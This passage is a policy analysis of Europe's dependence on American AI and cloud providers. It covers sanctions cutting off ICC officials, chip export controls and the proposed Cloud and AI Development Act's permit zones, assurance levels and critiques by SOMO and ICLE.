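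Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting stored files and keeping the keys. This is harder with an AI service, because the model has to work on readable text. Some chips can shield data while processing it, but customers then have to trust the chip's American designer.

The other dispute was about losing a service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court.

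Microsoft denies that, saying it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. That wording leaves open who disconnected Khan, and whether Microsoft would have done it if the court had refused. It is undisputed that one official lost one account because of American sanctions. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

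Sanctions have since affected more than Khan's email. The French AI and Digital Council notes that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who has been under American sanctions since 2025, no longer has access to American digital services. Microsoft's large data centres in the Netherlands, about an hour's drive from the court, did not preserve either man's access, because the sanctions applied to people and American companies had to obey them everywhere.

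### What control over chips adds

Chip controls work slowly because installed chips keep running. If Narvik's owner replaces the site's 82,000 chips evenly over four years, it needs about 20,500 new ones a year. An embargo as short as the June order would only delay a few deliveries. After a two-year embargo, half the chips would be overdue for replacement, and the site could not have grown.

But chip controls can reach companies that the June letter could not. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had hardware information. Commerce could stop the supply of these chips with the same kind of letter, and an embargo would hurt the most independent European providers as much as anyone else.

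Hosting gives some limited protection here. An American tenant wants new chips for its own site and would lobby for the licence. But the licence might cover only that tenant, leaving nearby European operators without any new chips.

### Other ways to protect access

Europe has several alternatives to hosting, and they protect against different things.

| Protection | An order against one American model | A long chip embargo | American demands for data |
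|---|---|---|---|
| American company's data centre in Europe | No | Perhaps, for that company | No |
| Contract with an American company | Help with licences and a fallback | No | No |
| European operator | Only with another model to run | No | Largely |
| Open-weight model on European-run servers | Yes, at lower quality | Until the chips are out of date | Largely |
| Threat to withhold European equipment | Perhaps, as a deterrent | Perhaps, as a deterrent | No |

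Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told reporters that Europe cannot develop rivals to Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. No contract can oblige Anthropic to break American law, but the June letter required a licence and did not formally ban every sale. A contract could therefore oblige the company to apply for a licence on the first day on behalf of the host's hospitals and security agencies, propose them for any list of trusted partners, and keep an older model running in the meantime. These promises would place little burden on the company, and a large customer could ask for them without hosting anything.

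Having a European operator mainly protects the data and the hardware. The EU's proposed assurance levels, which would grade cloud services by their exposure to foreign control, are aimed at risks to these. In June a European operator could not have kept Fable running either, but it could have rented the chips to someone with a different model, which an American owner might not have done. That is a reason to prefer sites like Narvik, where a European company owns the building, to sites that a hyperscaler owns outright.

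Open-weight models offer the best protection against an order like the June one, because Washington cannot recall a copy already on a European server. But the models have to be good enough. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese models to match Fable's capabilities within months, but a European ministry may not want to rely on them. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says that France's Mistral has "fallen far behind". Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop releasing their weights, and he wants several European providers.

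Running these models for a whole continent takes a lot of compute. This is the best security argument for building data centres in Europe, but it holds only if Europeans can decide what runs in them. If an American tenant has a long lease on every chip at a site, that site adds nothing to Europe's reserve of compute.

Europe's suppliers may give it more leverage than its data centres do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, so the effect would take months or years to appear. Refusing to service the installed machines would hurt sooner. But a chip shortage would also hurt Europe, and Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production, because the machines contain American parts, including light sources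 from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego.

Electrical equipment is a less famous example. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, also writing for CEPA, notes that American data centres depend on turbines, transformers and switchgear from companies such as Siemens, ABB and Schneider Electric, and that buyers wait more than two years for a transformer. Three European companies also hold 65 percent of the world submarine cable market. By the Carnegie estimate, delaying 10 gigawatts of American sites by one month would cost their owners about $4.6 billion, nearly forty times what a 100-megawatt European site earns in 18 days. The European manufacturers would lose sales and perhaps customers, and some have factories in the United States that a European export ban would not cover. Fedasiuk wants Europe to become indispensable in these industries as America's partner, and does not suggest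 an embargo. An embargo would be far out of proportion to the loss of one model for less than three weeks, though it would be a more credible response if Washington cut Europe off from all American models.

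## The Cloud and AI Development Act: more capacity, less dependence

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American export order, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which is meant to give Europe more data centres and make it less dependent on American cloud companies. These aims partly conflict, because American companies are the most likely to build and fill the new sites. The act deals with this by treating data centres and cloud services differently. Companies of any nationality could use the faster permits for data centres, but the most sensitive public-sector cloud contracts would go almost entirely to companies under European control.

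European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the Commission's figures.

### Faster permits

Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one acceleration zone, an area where data centres get faster permits. The authorities would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a "baseline permit". A developer would then need separate permits only for anything the baseline permit doesn't cover. Authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application.

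This could save developers a year or more, since permits currently take more than 24 months in most member states, according to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

But the baseline permit does not cover the grid connection, and the Act sets no deadline for one. Governments would have to analyse each zone's electricity needs, normally at least every three years, and grid companies would have to take the results into account in their plans. A developer near Paris who faces a nine-year wait for power gains nothing from getting a building permit a year earlier. The zones will work only where governments choose places with spare power. The Act directs governments to consider spare power but does not require them to choose places that have it.

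The environmental conditions are also loose. Governments would set their own sustainability requirements for the zones, using standard EU indicators such as energy and water use. The Commission argues that common rules prevent a race to the bottom, but countries could still compete by setting lenient limits or by deciding in less than 12 months. The EU-wide minimum standards the Commission plans to propose in 2027 would partly address this.

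The Commission could also designate data centres as "strategic projects", which could receive EU funding and national support within the EU's limits on state aid. A project would have to meet two of five criteria: supporting essential public services, being highly sustainable or innovative, helping stabilise the grid, using chips or servers designed or made in Europe, and relieving a regional shortage of compute. None of the criteria concerns who owns the site. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations*, says some projects could also get priority grid connections and lower network fees, but the Act's articles on zones and strategic projects provide for neither.

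The overall aim is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Jones Day puts present capacity at roughly 10 gigawatts and the cost of the expansion at about €200 billion, most of it privately funded. The additional 20 gigawatts would therefore cost €10 million per megawatt, less than a quarter of Loughton's published cost, so the €200 billion probably excludes most of the chips. At Loughton's cost per megawatt, 20 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost over €900 billion.

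### Four assurance levels

The Act aims to reduce dependence by requiring public buyers to choose cloud services that meet one of four "assurance levels", which grade a service's exposure to foreign control. The table draws on the proposal and on an account of its technical annex by Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington. The last column is a judgement based on current American law.

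| Level | Public services that need it | What a foreign-controlled provider must do | Could an American hyperscaler qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All those without a role in public order | Keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU; guarantee that it need not report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government | Probably |
| 2 | Those with a role in public order, such as some health or energy services | Also keep staff in the EU, pass an independent audit, and guard against foreign access to data, cut-offs, sanctions and trade controls | Uncertain |
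| 3 | More sensitive services | Come from a country the Commission has approved, and prove further safeguards | Not at present |
| 4 | The most critical, including defence | Nothing would be enough | No |

Each government would decide which of its services need level 2, 3 or 4. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* notes that these assessments would remain a national responsibility, with guidance from the Commission. A government that wanted to please an American investor could put more services at level 2, where the company might still compete. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate, which limits this risk.

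Level 2 is the hardest to predict. To reach it, a foreign-controlled company would have to avoid exposure to its home country's sanctions and trade controls, which American companies must obey everywhere. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the level a provider can realistically reach depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction. If auditors read the requirement strictly, American hyperscalers will get no higher than level 1. They might reach level 2 if auditors accept a separately run European subsidiary and encryption keys that only the customer holds.

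For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country that met six conditions. The United States would almost certainly not qualify today. An approved country must have no power to force a cloud company to cut off a service or apply sanctions that European law does not recognise. It must also not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology, as Washington did in June. The CLOUD Act could also conflict with a condition on government access to data. ComplexDiscovery explains that even a provider from an approved country would have to show that its owners could not disrupt the service or let their government see customer data.

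The *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026) from Eurosmart, an association of European digital-security companies, calls for closing level 3 to every provider under foreign control. The association fears that exceptions would blur the difference between the levels. American companies would not qualify anyway, so the change would mainly affect countries that might, perhaps Japan or Switzerland.

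Another gap in the levels is that they cover the service that delivers an AI model but not the model itself. A European cloud company could therefore run an American model for a ministry and still meet a high level. As the June order showed, that would protect the ministry's data but not its access to the model.

In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, public buyers would also award points for European content. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120. Suppose an American bidder scores 90 of the other 105 points and a European bidder scores 80. If the European gets the full bonus and the American gets none, the European wins by 95 to 90. Under the Act, the bonus must not be "decisive", which is hard to guarantee in a close contest. The points are for European technology, research and hardware, so an American company that develops its service in Munich could earn some too.

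### An American data centre in an acceleration zone

Suppose an American hyperscaler wants to build a 200-megawatt data centre in an acceleration zone near Leipzig to sell cloud services and access to an American AI model. It could use the baseline permit, the 12-month limit and the office that helps developers with their applications. If it added a large battery that helped the grid and an unusually efficient cooling system, it could also apply for strategic project status and public money.

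The company's access to public contracts would depend on the service. It could bid to host a town's library catalogue, which needs only level 1. If Germany put hospital records at level 2, the company could bid to host them once auditors had accepted its safeguards. It could not bid for a police database at level 3 until the Commission approved the United States, and it could never bid for a military system at level 4.

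Public buyers could make exceptions if no recognised service could do the job, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost far too much. Exceptions might be common at first for large AI systems, because Europe has few alternatives.

Private customers could still buy any cloud service they liked. Banks, energy companies and others in critical sectors could assess their own risks voluntarily, although the Commission could later make this compulsory for some of them. Most of an AI data centre's revenue is likely to come from private customers, so the faster permit is probably worth more to the hyperscaler than the public contracts it would lose.

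Selling the building to a German pension fund would not make those contracts available again, because the levels apply to the cloud provider as well as the property. A European cloud company that rented half the building from its American owner might qualify for level 3, depending on how auditors treated that ownership.

### SOMO: who would own and use the new sites?

The Dutch research group SOMO, which investigates multinational companies, expects Americans to gain most from the zones. For SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, researchers used market data to find the co-location companies (firms that build data centres and rent out the space) with at least five planned sites in Europe. There were five:

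| Company | Headquarters | SOMO's evidence on owners and tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Realty | United States | American companies hold over three-quarters of the shares; tenants include Oracle and Meta |
| Equinix | United States | Vanguard and BlackRock are major shareholders; it builds sites for the largest cloud companies |
| CyrusOne | United States | KKR and BlackRock control it; Amazon rents part of its Paris site |
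| Merlin Properties | Spain | Shareholders include Santander and BlackRock; a few tenants provide much of its data-centre revenue |
| Data4 | France | Brookfield has all the voting rights; most capacity is under long contracts with large technology companies |

The evidence about ownership is weaker than it looks. Brookfield is Canadian, and firms like Vanguard and BlackRock hold many of their shares on behalf of savers around the world. Equinix made that point in its reply to SOMO, and said it has over 10,500 customers, each providing less than a tenth of its revenue. American shareholders may take much of the profit, but they do not run the cloud services that hospitals rely on.

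The tenants matter more for dependence, and SOMO's case about them is strong. SOMO cites a McKinsey projection that large technology companies will account for 65 percent of European data-centre demand by 2028. The Commission acknowledges in its impact assessment that developers often lease new space to these companies to get a quicker return.

SOMO also doubts that Europe is short of data centres. It cites research by the think tank Leitmotiv, which found that Dutch data centres use about a third of their reserved grid capacity. Digital Realty's European sites are 69 percent full on average, and one is 6 percent full. These figures are good evidence that companies hold grid capacity they do not need, but weaker evidence of spare room for AI, because a half-empty building designed for 10-kilowatt racks cannot simply take racks that draw over 100 kilowatts.

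In a written answer that SOMO published in full, the Commission denied that American hyperscalers are the only cause of the shortage. It pointed to a clause requiring "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" use of resources in the zones, which is meant to stop companies from hoarding power or shutting out competitors. Smaller developers would get extra help with permits. The Commission conceded that it has incomplete data on how full the sites are, and said it would monitor this in future. It also said it had not estimated the zones' effect on electricity prices because too little of the data was verifiable.

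The clause addresses the complaint about hoarding but not the one about dependence. A hyperscaler could fill its building with its own servers and still comply. The clause might even prevent a government from reserving space for European companies, since that could count as discrimination. The estimates also leave out electricity prices, a serious omission in a plan to triple capacity, given what happened in Ireland.

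SOMO is less accurate in describing the zones as a way to bypass environmental assessments. The Act would keep the assessments but move much of the work earlier, before anyone knows which companies will build in the zone. Residents could object to the zone as a whole but would find it harder to object to a particular project later.

SOMO wants an immediate moratorium on data centres that large technology companies own or mainly use. If McKinsey's projection is right, this would block sites for about two-thirds of expected demand. It would leave more electricity for European providers, but the many European hospitals and businesses that use American clouds would face shortages until those providers could replace the lost capacity.

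Its other main proposal, which is more practical, is to license co-location companies only if they reserve a meaningful share of their space for European companies and public services. If European providers kept their 15 percent of a market three times as large, their business would triple but Europe would be just as dependent. Reserving a share of new sites could raise that percentage without stopping construction. The Act itself aims to increase European providers' market share by 2035 but does not say by how much.

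### ICLE: would Europe lose the best technology?

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank that favours light regulation, has the opposite worry. Shortly before the proposal, the heads of 25 European cloud companies were asking the EU to exclude providers subject to foreign law. ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, published at that time, argued that such a rule would hurt European users most, by pushing them towards worse computing clusters and away from models like Claude and GPT.

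Its main evidence is a ranking by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which tests how well cloud companies run large groups of AI chips. Only three companies based in the EU made the top three tiers: Scaleway, Gcore and Nebius, which split from Russia's Yandex in 2024. Just one of the four winners of a recent EU tender for sovereign cloud services was in those tiers. SemiAnalysis estimates that training a language model costs about 15 percent more on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one.

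The same ranking also weakens ICLE's argument, because it puts Amazon and Google in the third tier along with Scaleway and Gcore. A ministry that moved from Amazon to Scaleway would stay in the same tier. It would also be unlikely to train a large model itself, so the extra training cost would hardly affect it. Limited supply is a bigger problem than quality, since ICLE expects shortages of chips and memory to last through at least 2027 and says that large buyers have already booked much of the best capacity.

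The Commission's proposal is also much milder than the rule ICLE feared. It restricts only public buyers and leaves AI models out of the levels. ICLE's objection would be much stronger if the Commission used its power to impose conditions on private companies in critical sectors.

ICLE is right that European ownership does not fully protect against foreign law. It cites a case in which a Canadian court demanded data that the French company OVH stored in Europe. The Act would partly address this problem. From level 2 up, a European provider with subsidiaries abroad would have to separate them from its European business, according to Inside Global Tech.

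### Binding law and the timetable

CFG supports the zones but wanted stricter rules for them. Its response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, *AI data centres in Europe*, proposed "special compute zones" and argued that only a binding EU regulation could create them quickly, because 27 countries would each put a directive into national law at their own pace.

The Commission did choose a regulation, but left out much of what would have made CFG's version effective:

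| | CFG's compute zones | Acceleration zones in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time for a permit | 180 days | 12 months |
| If the authority misses the deadline | Automatic approval | No consequence specified |
| Power for each zone | 200 MW at first, 500 to 1,000 MW by 2030 | No minimum |
| Public reporting by data centres | Water use, heat reuse and hourly emissions | No new duty |

Automatic approval could let a dangerous project go ahead just because an office was short of staff. A more serious weakness is that the Act sets no minimum size for the areas governments must designate, so a government could comply by choosing a small industrial estate with little spare power.

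The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main points of dispute. According to ICLE, before the proposal came out, France wanted strict rules on foreign control, while the Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands reportedly preferred to manage the risks without a European-only rule.

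ICLE gives the end of 2027 as the target for adoption. If the EU meets that target, governments would have to designate their zones by mid-2028, but most of the Act would apply only from the end of that year. A developer that applied for a permit then might get it at the end of 2029 and would still have to build the data centre. The zones can therefore contribute very little to the Commission's goal of tripling capacity by 2030, though they could help meet the later end of its target range.

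### The public alternative: seven gigafactories

The EU also wants to build some compute of its own. As of July 2026, it planned seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for European users, with €10 billion of EU money. If each has about 100,000 chips, as in the original plan for five, they would have about 700,000 in total and need 1 to 1.5 gigawatts. That is roughly 1 to 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's New Carlisle site, but only 5 to 8 percent of the 20 gigawatts that the EU wants to add.

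The EU's €10 billion would not be enough either. At the price assumed for Loughton, 700,000 chips would cost about €40 billion, so the EU could buy a quarter of them and would have nothing left for the buildings. National governments and private investors would have to pay for the rest.

The likely users are European researchers, start-ups, public bodies and AI developers such as Mistral. The Act would also set aside public computing time for "frontier AI priority projects", in which at least three member states pool their resources. The EU would match their contribution as far as its own share of capacity allowed. These users need the compute, but many cannot pay much for it. Grimm noted that the large European companies that could pay do not need that much. Private investors may therefore want American tenants too, but chips rented to them would not be available to Europeans.

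The gigafactories are too small to replace American data centres, but they could run open models for hospitals, governments and other essential users if access were cut off again.

### Terms a host can set

A host government can also attach conditions to the data centres that American companies build, such as reserved capacity, payment for grid works, new clean power, public disclosure and guaranteed access to AI models. European governments have made some of these conditions binding, but not the ones that would do most to reduce dependence.

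| Term | How far European hosts have got |
|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | Amsterdam asked and Equinix refused; Norway got a vague promise at Narvik |
| Payment for grid works | Norway normally makes large customers pay part of the cost; Britain asks for it, but it is compulsory only for strategic sites that want extra help |
| New clean power | Ireland requires it for large new sites, within six years |
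| Disclosure | The EU requires reports but keeps the figures for each site confidential |
| Guaranteed access | No data-centre deal included it as of June 2026 |

Amsterdam failed mainly because it acted too late, when it had nothing left to withhold. The city asked Equinix and other companies to keep some space for Dutch and European customers, but Equinix's Dutch director answered that the company would not change its business model. Equinix later told SOMO that the city had raised the idea only after granting the permits, and that the responsible alderman had publicly accepted that data centres could choose their own customers.

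A government that asked for reserved capacity before granting a permit could offer faster approval in return. For example, it could approve a 100-megawatt site a year faster than usual if the owner agreed to hold 10 megawatts open for hospitals, universities and European companies for the first six months. By the Carnegie estimates, the faster approval is worth about $550 million. A full site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so leaving a tenth of it empty for six months would cost at most $120 million. That is far less than the owner would gain, and the loss would be much smaller if customers took the space early.

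The condition would need to specify an amount, a price and a period, none of which the promise at Narvik included. It would also have to comply with the Act's ban on discrimination in the zones. Reserving space for public services, whoever supplies them, would probably be safer than reserving it for companies of a particular nationality. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by stating in the Act that governments may reserve space in this way.

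They could also require sites in the zones to publish their electricity and water use. The Act's sustainability indicators come from the same 2024 regulation that makes each site's figures confidential, so even if a zone had strict water limits, residents could not check whether a data centre was meeting them.

Guaranteed access is harder to secure, because no condition set by a host country can override an American export order. Such a condition would help only if a company chose to serve its home market first.

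The strictest binding terms so far come from Ireland and Norway, where developers want far more power than the grid can supply. A region trying to attract its first large data centre has less bargaining power, and the developer can threaten to go to a neighbour that asks for less. Minimum terms in the Act would remove that threat within the EU, though companies could still choose Britain or Norway.
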